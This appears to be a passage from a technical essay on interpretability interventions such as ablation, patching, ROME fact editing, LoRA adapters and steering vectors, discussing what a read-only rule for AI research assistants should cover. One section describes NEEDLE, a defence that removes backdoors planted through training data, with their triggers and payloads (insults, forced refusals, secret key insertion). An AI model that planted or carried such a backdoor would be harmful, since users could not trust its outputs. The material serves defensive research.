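The proof requires every earlier contribution to be free of r. Suppose the editor leaves the embedding matrix unedited, and the stream before the component in the example is (1, 0). After the addition the stream is (4, 3), and a hook that removes r leaves (1.12, −0.84). Editing the component's matrix removes r only from that component's output, so the stream becomes (1, 0) + (0.48, −0.36) = (1.48, −0.36), which still contains 0.6 units of r.

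Ablating at only some layers causes the same problem. A hook at layer 20 removes everything the first 19 layers wrote along r, while editing layer 20's weights removes only what layer 20 writes along r. Editing the earlier layers too would remove the rest, but it would also change what those layers read from one another, which the hook does not change.

An editor could try changing the matrices that read from the stream after layer 20 instead of the ones that write to it. In a model without normalisation, this would reproduce an ablation that continued through all the later layers. But as Vu and Nguyen note, current models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 normalise the stream before each attention layer and MLP reads it, so it matters whether r is removed before or after normalisation. If the stream is (3, 3), a hook removes r first and leaves (0.48, −0.36), which normalisation rescales to about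 (1.13, −0.85). An edited reading matrix removes r after normalisation has turned (3, 3) into (1, 1), which leaves (0.16, −0.12), a vector with the same direction but about seven times smaller.

Ablating at selected positions fails for the same reason as steering at selected positions, since a matrix, like a bias, acts on every word.

Models that normalise each component's output before adding it to the stream cause trouble here too. They include Gemma 2, Gemma 3, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 and OLMo-3. Normalisation rescales the output, then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, called a gain. Suppose the gains are 1 and 2. The edited matrix outputs (0.48, −0.36), which has no part along r, but normalisation turns it into about (1.13, −1.70), which does. An editor who knows the gains can choose a different direction to remove so that nothing along r survives, but the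 remaining numbers will still have the wrong size, because normalisation enlarges a small output to the standard size.

Ignoring this normalisation can cause large errors. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports summing what individual heads wrote to the stream in OLMo-3. Without the normalisation, the ratio of the total to the correct figure was 3.05. Multiplying each head's output by the scaling factor for that token brought the ratio to 0.9999. On Llama 3.1, which normalises only before reading from the stream, the ratio was 1.0008 without any correction. Because the scaling factor is different for every token, researchers can include it in an analysis but cannot build it into a fixed matrix.

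### Removing a backdoor permanently

Some safety work, such as removing a backdoor, needs a permanent change to the weights. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants through the training data and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A repaired weight file protects everyone who uses it, whereas a hook protects only the people who install it. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026) adapts directional ablation to this purpose in a method called NEEDLE.

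The researchers planted backdoors in two models with about four billion weights each, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. One backdoor made the model answer "You are stupid!", another made it give a fixed refusal to harmless requests, and a third made it insert a secret password-like key into code. Each backdoor had two versions, one triggered by a nonsense word in the prompt and the other by a line stating the current year, for a total of six attacks on each model.

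For each attack, Kim and colleagues took 100 prompts, made a copy of each with the trigger added, and recorded the residual stream while the model answered. The difference between the average recordings with and without the trigger, after some cleaning up, gave a backdoor direction for each layer. They then edited the matrices that write to the stream.

Removing that direction alone had a side effect. In Gemma, it cut the success rate of one insult backdoor from 100% to 5.5%, but the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in turning down such requests, so removing one damaged the others. Kim and colleagues changed the formula to protect four of these directions. With b as the backdoor direction and R as a matrix whose columns are the protected directions, the edit is:

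u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/(uᵀu)

The vector u is the part of b that does not overlap with the protected directions. Suppose we take the earlier matrix with b = (0.6, 0.8) and protect the direction (1, 0), which is the first number in the output. Then u = (0, 0.8), and the new matrix is [[1, 2], [−0.75, −1.5]]. For z = (1, 1), the output changes from (3, 3) to (3, −2.25). The new output has no part along b, and its first number is still 3, whereas ordinary directional ablation changed it to 0.48. But the output moves further, by 5.25 instead of 4.2. The more b overlaps with the protected directions, the larger the edit has to be.

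NEEDLE applies this edit to layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer it makes a small correction, because edits to the early layers slightly disturb the protected directions in later ones. In Gemma the correction is approximate because of normalisation.

Averaged over the six attacks, the backdoors' success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5% in Qwen. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1% in both models. The rate of harmful answers rose by 3.95 points in Gemma and fell by 3.74 in Qwen. Kim and colleagues compared these results with those of four defences that retrain the model. Only one, CROW, came close on either model. It cut the success rate in Gemma to 5%, but it reduced the model's ability by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful answers by almost 20 points.

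The results varied by backdoor. NEEDLE removed the key-inserting backdoor completely in both models, but the fixed-refusal backdoor still worked 11.5% or 15.5% of the time in Qwen, depending on the trigger. This weakness is predictable, because a backdoor that makes the model refuse lies close to the directions NEEDLE protects. One rival method, which retrains the model on triggered prompts paired with normal answers, did as well as NEEDLE or better on most of the insult and refusal attacks, but the key-inserting backdoors still worked in 84% to 91.5% of cases after the retraining.

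NEEDLE differs from directional ablation in the residual stream because it leaves the embedding matrix and the first 11 layers unchanged and uses a different direction in each layer it edits. When Kim and colleagues extended the edit to all 34 layers of Gemma, it removed the insult backdoor completely, but the loss on ability tests rose from about 0.2% to 4%. They had also tested the protected directions using hooks, but the permanent edit needed its own tests because those hooks acted on only one layer and only from the last word of the prompt onwards.

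The main limitation is that someone must already have found the trigger. The backdoors were also artificial, and Kim and colleagues leave to later work whether further training could restore a removed backdoor.

An AI assistant under a read-only rule could do most of this work. Finding the directions takes only forward passes, and a hook on a component's output can simulate each edit to its output matrix, including the corrections. The assistant could calculate the final matrices and test their effects without changing any weights. It could not save the repaired model, so a person would have to review and install the new matrices. This would add little delay and ensure that a human checked the change before it became permanent.

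### Activation patching on a simple sentence

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model carry a particular piece of information. The sentences about Mary and John are a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

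Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives a clear example. In the first run, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and a program saves its activations. The right answer is "Mary". The second run uses the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the right answer is "John".

In the third run, the model reads the altered sentence again. When the forward pass reaches the component under study, a hook replaces that component's activation with the one saved from the original sentence, so every later layer works with a mixture of the two runs. If the answer moves from "John" back towards "Mary", the component carries information that helps to decide between the names. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest.

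To measure the shift, researchers compare the scores, or logits, that the model gives to the two names before turning its scores into probabilities. Let D be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this scale:

effect = (D patched − D altered) / (D original − D altered)

If D is 3 in the original run, −3 in the altered run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the original preference. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the preference completely.

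Wang and colleagues used patching and related methods to work out how GPT-2 small does the task. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice. A second group, the S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject of the sentence), uses that signal to reduce the attention that later heads pay to the repeated name. The three name-copying heads then attend mostly to the other name and copy it into the answer. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside this 26-head circuit, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. Zhang and Nanda tested the S-Inhibition Heads by patching. Across 500 sentences, restoring the heads' values gave an effect of 1.04, a full recovery.

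The result depends on how the researcher alters the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the repeated name instead of swapping it for the other one, the same patch recovered only 0.49. The noise had disrupted the name-copying heads, so correct input from the S-Inhibition Heads was no longer enough. Zhang and Nanda also found only one of the three name-copying heads when they swapped the second mention of the name, but all three in almost every version of the test when they replaced the first two names. CeSIA's *Interventional Methods*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, instead replaces the first "John" with "Bob" so that no name repeats and the answer becomes ambiguous.

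Patching can also run in the opposite direction, with activations from the altered sentence going into the original one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions test different things. Patching original activations into the altered run shows which components are enough to restore the answer, while patching altered activations into the original run shows which components are necessary for it. If an answer needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring the answer back, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A works, and corrupting A makes no difference. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real example of the second case.

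### Why no weight edit can reproduce patching

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines the patched model as M(x, a), where x is the input and a is the value that the experimenter inserts. Patching is difficult to write into the weights because an ordinary model, even with edited weights, is a function of x alone.

In the earlier toy model, where a = 2x₁ − x₂ and the output is 3a, patching the activation from (1, 1) into a run on (4, 1) gave an output of 3. Patching in the activation from (2, 1) instead gives 9. No single set of weights can reproduce both results, because the edited model would have to give two different outputs for the same input.

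Resample ablation cannot be written into the weights for the same reason, since it is patching with a randomly chosen source. It can give different probabilities on two runs of the same sentence, whereas a model with fixed weights gives the same probabilities each time. Averaging over many random sources does not help, because a single constant may not reproduce the average result in every later layer. In the earlier example, where the component outputs 1 or 3 and a later layer squares it, the average result was 5. A constant of about 2.24 would also give 5 after squaring. But if another layer used the output without squaring it, resampling would give that layer an average of 2, while the constant would give it 2.24.

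If the experimenter always patches from the same source, though, the inserted value never changes, as in mean ablation. Setting the toy model's first two weights to zero and adding a bias of 1 makes it output 3 for every input, just as patching from (1, 1) does. In a language model, a bias can hold only one list of numbers, but a saved run contains a different list for each position in the text. Patching from a fixed source therefore has an equivalent weight edit only if the experimenter inserts the same list at every position.

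In a typical patching experiment, the source of the patched activations changes with the input, since each sentence has its own altered partner. An architect could in principle build a model that creates the partner sentence, runs it through a second copy of the network and passes the activations across. But that would be a new, larger model, which could not be made by changing the old model's weights.

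Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to trace their circuit, is even less like a weight edit. It changes a component's output for only one chosen later component, while the others receive the original. But a component has a single output matrix, and everything downstream takes its result from the same shared stream. Even if the inserted value were zero, zeroing that matrix would remove the output for all later components.

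A fixed steering vector might still approximate patching, since steering vectors are usually averages of the differences between runs that patching transfers one at a time. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on a Qwen model and a Llama model in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* Steering had little effect when the vector was about as large as the natural difference between two runs. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, and they achieved 54% and 82% of the effect the researchers used as a reference. Patching at a single layer produced less than 2% of the gain from patching through all the remaining layers. Steering and patching can lead to the same answer, but Shih and colleagues conclude that the steered model need not be doing the same computation.

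Patching and ablation also measure different things. In the toy model, patching from (1, 1) lowers the output for (4, 1) by 18, which is the weight, 3, times the difference between the two activations, 7 and 1. Zero ablation lowers it by 21, which is 3 times the whole activation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of this result and constructs cases in which patching any one of several components restores an answer, although none of them is individually necessary. Patching results can guide permanent edits, including edits to a stored fact, but a component that restores an answer when patched is not necessarily one whose weights should be edited.

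Given these results, whether an equivalent weight edit exists is a bad test for what a read-only rule should forbid. The test would prohibit zero-ablating a single attention head, even when this barely changes the model's behavior, but permit replacing the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer, which makes the model give the other run's answer whatever its own prompt says. Equivalence is more useful for judging what someone could do with an experiment's records. As with steering, the log of a directional ablation contains everything someone with write access needs to build the edited model. The log of a patching experiment contains two prompts, a component and a list of positions. A reviewer can use it to reproduce the patched answer, but it doesn't specify weights that would give patched answers to new prompts.

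## Temporary weight edits, adapters and models that learn while running

A simpler rule would treat any difference between the weights before and after the work as a violation. It would forbid some changes that have almost no effect on a model's answers, and it would allow developers to teach a model a great deal without changing its original file. The rule would be easy to check, because a computer can quickly calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes.

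### Weight changes that leave the model the same

Converting weights to a lower precision rewrites nearly all of them. Training programs often store each weight in four bytes, while programs that run the finished model usually use two or fewer. A common two-byte format, bfloat16, stores 0.1 as about 0.1001. The converted file has a different hash, but the model's answers normally change very little.

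Interpretability software can also change a model's weights in memory to make the model easier to analyse. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* explains how TransformerLens, a library many researchers use for patching and ablation, does this. One option moves the gains, which are learned numbers that rescale a normalised list, into the matrix that multiplies the rescaled list. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1 and the matrix is [[1, 2], [3, 0]]. The gains turn the normalised input (1, 1) into (2, 1), and the matrix turns that into (4, 6). Doubling the matrix's first column gives [[2, 2], [6, 0]], which turns (1, 1) into (4, 6) directly, so both gains can be set to 1.

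Another option subtracts an average from the final matrix, which shifts the scores of all possible next words by the same amount. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 2 become 1, −1 and 0, but the probabilities stay at about 67%, 9% and 24%.

Older versions of the library made these changes by default when loading a model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced that the new loading system keeps the original weights unless the researcher asks for the rewriting. Some analyses still need the rewriting, such as measuring how much each component contributes to the final scores, so a ban on changing weights in memory would interfere with ordinary read-only research. The library cannot undo the rewriting, so researchers must reload the model to recover the original weights. The change is harmless but hard to reverse, which is another reason not to treat reversibility as a measure of risk.

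Even a mathematically exact rewrite can change the output slightly through rounding. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns about mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding error can send a word to a different sub-network, which makes the error larger. In the two-byte version of Mixtral, one such model, the scores typically differed from the original model's by about 0.002. An inspector who compares answers instead of hashes would have to decide how much difference to allow.

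### Editing a single fact

Researchers also make weight edits that do change a model's answers, often only to test the edits. Factual editing is a well-studied example. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model stores a fact, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues disrupted this answer by adding random noise to the numbers that encode "Space Needle", then patched in the original activations to see which ones restored it.

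Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

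They then developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix, the final matrix W of a single MLP. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers k that represents the subject goes in and a list v that represents the fact comes out. To find k, a program puts short random texts in front of the subject's name, runs the model on each and averages the MLP's internal activations. To find v, it searches for an output that would make the model give the new answer without disturbing its general description of the subject. Neither step changes the weights. The final step does:

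W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which inputs the layer usually receives and helps the edit avoid disturbing other facts. For a simple example, let C be the identity matrix, W = [[1, 2], [3, 0]] and k = (1, 1). The original output is (3, 3). If the new output should be (2, 6), the formula gives W′ = [[0.5, 1.5], [4.5, 1.5]], which turns (1, 1) into (2, 6). For the input (1, −1), which is at right angles to k, both matrices give (−1, 3).

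Meng and colleagues edited false facts into GPT-2 XL, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model preferred the new answer in 100% of cases on the original question and in 96.4% on rephrased questions. It still preferred the right answer for similar subjects in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. The edits work in only one direction, so after changing the location the model gives for the Space Needle, a second edit is needed to change which landmark it associates with Seattle.

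As with removing a backdoor, only the last step needs write access, and a hook can simulate it. If ΔW is the difference between the new matrix and the old one, then:

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz

A hook that reads z and adds ΔWz to the layer's output therefore gives the same result as the edit, and this works for a change to any matrix. Constant steering also has an equivalent bias edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found that ROME edits across many middle layers of GPT-2 XL approximately matched an intervention on a single direction in the activations.

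Most experimental edits only need to last while a program tests the edited model, so the result doesn't have to be saved and the original file never changes. The program does have to restore the weights before the next test, and subtracting the edit doesn't always do this exactly. Suppose a bfloat16 weight is 0.1001 and the edit adds 3. The format rounds 3.1001 to 3.09375, and subtracting 3 leaves 0.09375, which is about 6% too small. It is safer to reload a saved copy and compare its hash with the original. A read-only rule that allowed temporary edits could require this check after every test, since an edit left in place would affect all the later results.

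### Locating a fact does not show where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing was little help in choosing which layer to edit in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. For each of 652 facts, the paper compared the layers that tracing picked out with the layers where ROME worked best. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there.

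ROME still worked, with an average score of more than 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers, so a fact can be edited in places where the model doesn't store it. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the editing task more like tracing. Across these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

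Later studies mostly support this result. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With ordinary steering vectors, the heads that seemed most related to truthfulness worked much better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible change for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 heads picked at random and trained one at a time, five matched the effect of training without restrictions. The earlier advantage had come from the weakness of the interventions, not from their location.

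In a few cases, tracing does predict where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which used human corrections of AI agents to decide where to edit, found no way to predict with little compute, before training, whether local editing would beat teaching the model to imitate the corrections.

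A tracing report from a read-only assistant would therefore rarely show the best place to edit. To find that place, the assistant would have to use hooks to simulate edits in several places.

Damage can also build up when edits are kept. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) found that after 1,000 edits in a row, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to between 21% and 28%, about chance, in three of five combinations of model and editing method. The edits themselves still scored 100%. Under more realistic questioning, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that all but one of the editing methods it tested had an average success rate of only 9.3% after a series of edits. Even single edits can be shallow. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that many apparent successes relied on shortcuts and failed on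 negated questions. Discarding each edit before making the next keeps damage from accumulating, but an inspector checking a saved edit's effects must test the whole model, not only the edited fact.

### Adapters

An adapter changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. The commonest kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two small matrices to a large one:

W′ = W + γBA

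W is an original weight matrix, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains almost 17 million weights. A is then r × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × r, where r is the rank. Together, A and B contain about 131,000 numbers at rank 16 and 8,192 at rank 1.

B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training then changes only A and B. When the model runs, the program computes Wx and adds γB(Ax) without writing to W. The original file therefore stays unchanged, and the adapter goes into a small separate file. One server can keep a single copy of the original model in memory and use a different adapter for each customer.

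Someone can also merge the adapter by calculating W + γBA and saving the result as a new weight file. Apart from rounding, the merged model produces the same outputs as the original model with the adapter attached, but its weight file has a different hash from the original. A rule that checks only the original file's hash would therefore allow a trained adapter but forbid the merged model.

*LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, LoRA of high enough rank performed as well as full fine-tuning and took about two thirds as much computation per training pass. It performed worse when the training set contained more information than the adapter could store, when the adapter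 covered only the attention layers, and in some cases when each update used a large batch of examples.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a score, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines attribute this to how little information each score provides. In one experiment, the model tried about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. If each attempt provides one bit of information, training has to store only 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for all of Llama-3.1-8B has three million numbers, which is more than enough to store them.

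In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, using 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning from another model, DeepSeek R1. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model. It raised the model's score on problems from a 2024 maths competition from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning. On three tests, the adapter achieved between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Checking only that the model's weight file was unchanged would not detect this improvement.

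### A rank-one adapter as a steering vector

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. Leaving out the scaling factor, the layer computes:

(W + baᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x)b

The adapter adds the vector b scaled by a·x, so the strength of the edit depends on the input, unlike in constant steering. Wang and Veitch use this identity to turn a weight change into an activation edit.

The ROME edit has this form too. In the earlier example, ΔW is [[−0.5, −0.5], [1.5, 1.5]], which is the outer product of b = (−0.5, 1.5) and a = (1, 1). For the input (1, 1) the strength is 2, so the edit adds (−1, 3) to the layer's output. For (2, 2) it adds (−2, 6), and for (1, −1) the strength is zero, so it adds nothing. A factual edit is therefore a steering vector that acts strongly when the model processes text about the chosen subject and weakly elsewhere.

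A higher-rank adapter adds several vectors at once, each with its own strength. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a design that limits how many vectors can be active for any input, which makes it easier to see what each one does.

Some trained adapters hardly vary the strength of what they add. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on Google's Gemma 3 12B for tasks such as learning to make risky choices or working out which city a codename stood for from its distances to other cities. When they applied a rank-64 adapter to one layer, nearly everything it added lay along a single direction, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Steering vectors trained directly matched or beat the adapters on the risk, city and number-function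 tasks. By contrast, when Ward and colleagues used directions from their reasoning adapter as constant steering vectors, they had to make them more than 50 times larger than the normal activations before the effect was noticeable, and the model then kept interrupting itself with "Wait". The varying strength probably mattered for that adapter.

A read-only rule that allows steering but bans adapters needs a criterion to separate them. One possible criterion is whether the method requires training. Making a steering vector by subtracting activations takes only forward passes, while adapters and the steering vectors of Wang, Engels and colleagues are trained by repeatedly adjusting numbers to reduce an error. Training is easier to check for than the number of vectors or how much their strengths vary. But this criterion would also restrict the search for v in ROME, which adjusts a vector in the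 same way without changing any weights.

### Models that change their own weights while running

Some models rewrite numbers that act as weights while they read a text. Researchers call these numbers fast weights. Linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, is an example. For each word i, the layer computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. A later word produces a query q, and the layer adds up the earlier values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query:

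Σ (kᵢ·q)vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Suppose the first word has the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 3), and the second has the key (0, 1) and the value (1, −1). For the query (1, 1), the left side gives (2, 3) + (1, −1) = (3, 2). The matrix on the right side is [[2, 1], [3, −1]], and multiplying it by (1, 1) also gives (3, 2). A programmer can store either the keys and values, which look like activations, or the matrix, which looks like a weight matrix and changes with every word. Whether "the weights changed" therefore depends on a programming choice that doesn't affect the model's output.

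Test-time training goes further and runs training steps on the text that the model is reading. Before the model answers, the program changes some of the weights to reduce an error that it can measure without knowing the answer to the user's question, such as the error in predicting the next word of the user's document. This can give the same result as fast weights. If a matrix M starts at zero and the error is half the squared length of Mk − v, one training step with a step size of 1 sets M to vkᵀ, which equals the fast-weight matrix after one word.

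How long weight changes last matters more than what people call them. If the program resets the weights after each document, the model starts every document with the same weights. If it keeps the changes, the model in use gradually moves away from the one evaluators tested. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for customers, has explored the idea of continuously merging rank-one adapters into a model on the same chips that answer requests. The file on disk could stay the same, so an inspector would have to check the weights in memory.

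A strict ban on changing weights would stop an assistant from running a model that uses test-time training. A rule could avoid this by allowing updates that are part of the model's normal operation, as long as the program discards them after each run.

### Does a prompt change the weights?

Since unchanged weights guarantee little, a rule could instead refer to effective weights, meaning the weights an unmodified program would need to give the same answers. This would cover steering vectors and adapters, but it might also forbid prompting, as might a rule based on Ostermann and colleagues' definition of adaptation.

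Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give this objection a mathematical basis. In a transformer, attention carries information from the prompt into the input of the MLP. Let a be the MLP's input at some word without the prompt, and let δ be what the prompt adds to it. Dherin and colleagues proved that, instead of using the prompt, one can get the same output by adding this to the MLP's first matrix W:

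ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

This is the ROME formula with C left out. With the same matrix W as before, suppose the prompt changes the MLP's input from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which changes the output from (3, 3) to (2, 6). The edited matrix from the fact example, [[0.5, 1.5], [4.5, 1.5]], gives (2, 6) for the input (1, 1) without any prompt. In real transformers, the full formula also changes a bias. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a 10-layer transformer trained on simple prediction problems, and the two versions agreed to about one part in a million. The computer never calculates this weight change when it processes a prompt, but the result is the same.

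But the weight change is different for each word. Suppose that at another word the same prompt changes the input from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The output should then be (4, 0), but the edited matrix turns (0, 1) into (1.5, 1.5). Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed weight change can reproduce a prompt exactly. An equivalent weight edit has to work for every input. If the rule counted only edits that meet this condition as changes to the effective weights, it would allow prompting, and the objection would fail.

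The drawback of that answer is that the rule would also allow activation patching, conditional steering and steering at selected positions, because no fixed weight edit can reproduce them either. It would still cover constant steering, which acts as a new bias, and most adapters. The exemption for prompts would also be less secure than it looks, because a fixed edit that approximates a prompt's effect may be good enough. Dherin and colleagues combined the weight changes for up to 100 sample inputs into one fixed "thought patch". In a single-layer model, the patched model's answers to new inputs came closer to those of the prompted model as the number of samples grew.

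A better rule would count as part of the model anything, besides the text of the current conversation, that someone would need to reproduce the model's answers. This would include the original weights and any adapter, steering vector or hook. It would exclude prompts, which are in the text, and fast weights that the program builds only from that text. Fast weights that the program carried over from an earlier conversation would count, because nobody could work them out from the current one.

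## How much ability steering can add to a model

Counting steering vectors as part of a model would add record-keeping to a lot of ordinary interpretability research. That extra work is easier to justify if steering can make a model better at difficult tasks as well as change its tone. In several experiments on maths problems, steering closed most of the performance gap between a model before and after reasoning training. The largest gains came from vectors that researchers had trained rather than computed by averaging activations.

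### Steering a base model with a reasoning model alongside

A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers have two main ways to turn it into a reasoning model, which works through problems step by step. They can use reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, or distillation, which trains the model on solutions written by another reasoning model.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the performance of reasoning models using unmodified base models and a few steering vectors. They recorded the reasoning model's activations for each sentence it wrote, then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits activations into separate patterns, to sort the sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as breaking a problem into parts or doing a calculation. For each kind, they trained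 one steering vector in the base model, along with a small network that sets its strength. They trained on the reasoning model's solutions to 9,794 questions, adjusting the vectors to make the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's next token where the two disagreed.

During a test, the base model and the reasoning model run side by side. The program steers the base model only when the two disagree on the next token. It then uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a vector and adds it to the base model's activations. In the pairs where the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, the program steered about 5% to 12% of tokens.

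On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights solved 69.5% without steering and 95.5% with it, while the reasoning model solved 97.2%. On MATH500, which has harder problems, the scores were 61.1%, 81.8% and 95.8%. Across three maths tests and four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on average. Across four distilled models, it closed only 11%. Steering made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse on GSM8K, from 45.6% to 44.0%, while its distilled version scored 94.3%.

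The gain depended on the choice of vectors. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random vectors of the same size, the two models they tested did worse than with no steering. When they chose the kind of vector at random, steering closed 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method.

The base models received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues did this so that any reasoning in the base model would come from the steering, but a better prompt might have closed part of the gap by itself. The method also requires running the reasoning model, and anyone who can do that could use it directly. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence of what base models can do than as a practical way to get a stronger model.

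### Training only the steering vectors

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, did without the second model. They added one vector at the end of each layer, kept every original weight fixed and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model attempted each problem several times, and an attempt earned a reward only if it had the correct answer in a box. They compared the result with full fine-tuning and a rank-4 LoRA adapter, both trained in the same way. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500 after training on other problems from the same collection:

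| Model | No training | Steering vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 51 | 54 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29 | 65 | 69 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 22 | 24 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

Steering beat full fine-tuning on the first model and came within about five points of it on the others. It may have done better on the first model because adjusting so few numbers leaves less room for overfitting.

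The gains look larger than they are because the untrained scores are so low. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K in Sinii and colleagues' experiment, which sampled answers at random and counted only those in a box. It scored 45.6% in Venhoff and colleagues' tests, which used a judge model to grade answers and always chose the most likely next token. Some of the model's rise to 70.4% after training on GSM8K must therefore come from learning to present answers properly and make fewer random errors.

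The measured gain from steering depends heavily on how the untrained model chooses its tokens. In a follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores on six maths tests. Steering reached 42.9% and full fine-tuning 43.8%. The untrained model scored 14.3% when it sampled its answers, as the trained versions did, but 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, always choosing the most likely token raised the untrained score from 11.7% to 21.5%. Steering reached 25.8% and full fine-tuning 26.4%, so most of the apparent gain was available without any training.

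A single vector at one middle layer raised the Qwen model's score to 40.0%. A vector at the last layer raised it less, mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of each prompt, the untrained model's score rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. Adding "To" did not reproduce the effects of vectors in earlier layers.

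Vectors can also work in related models. Vectors trained in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the chat version 94% as much as the chat version's own vectors did. Results for other pairs varied widely, and vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the chat version worse. A rule against an assistant training vectors would therefore also have to address vectors that someone else had trained in a similar model.

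### Larger tests in 2026

Cai, Cao and colleagues extended the work to science questions, coding and following detailed instructions in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026). They trained five models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, then trained steering vectors to make the original models imitate the improved versions. On most tasks, one fixed vector in each steered layer recovered more than 85% of the gain. For Qwen3-4B, this took 16 vectors totaling 40,960 numbers, or about one number for every 100,000 weights.

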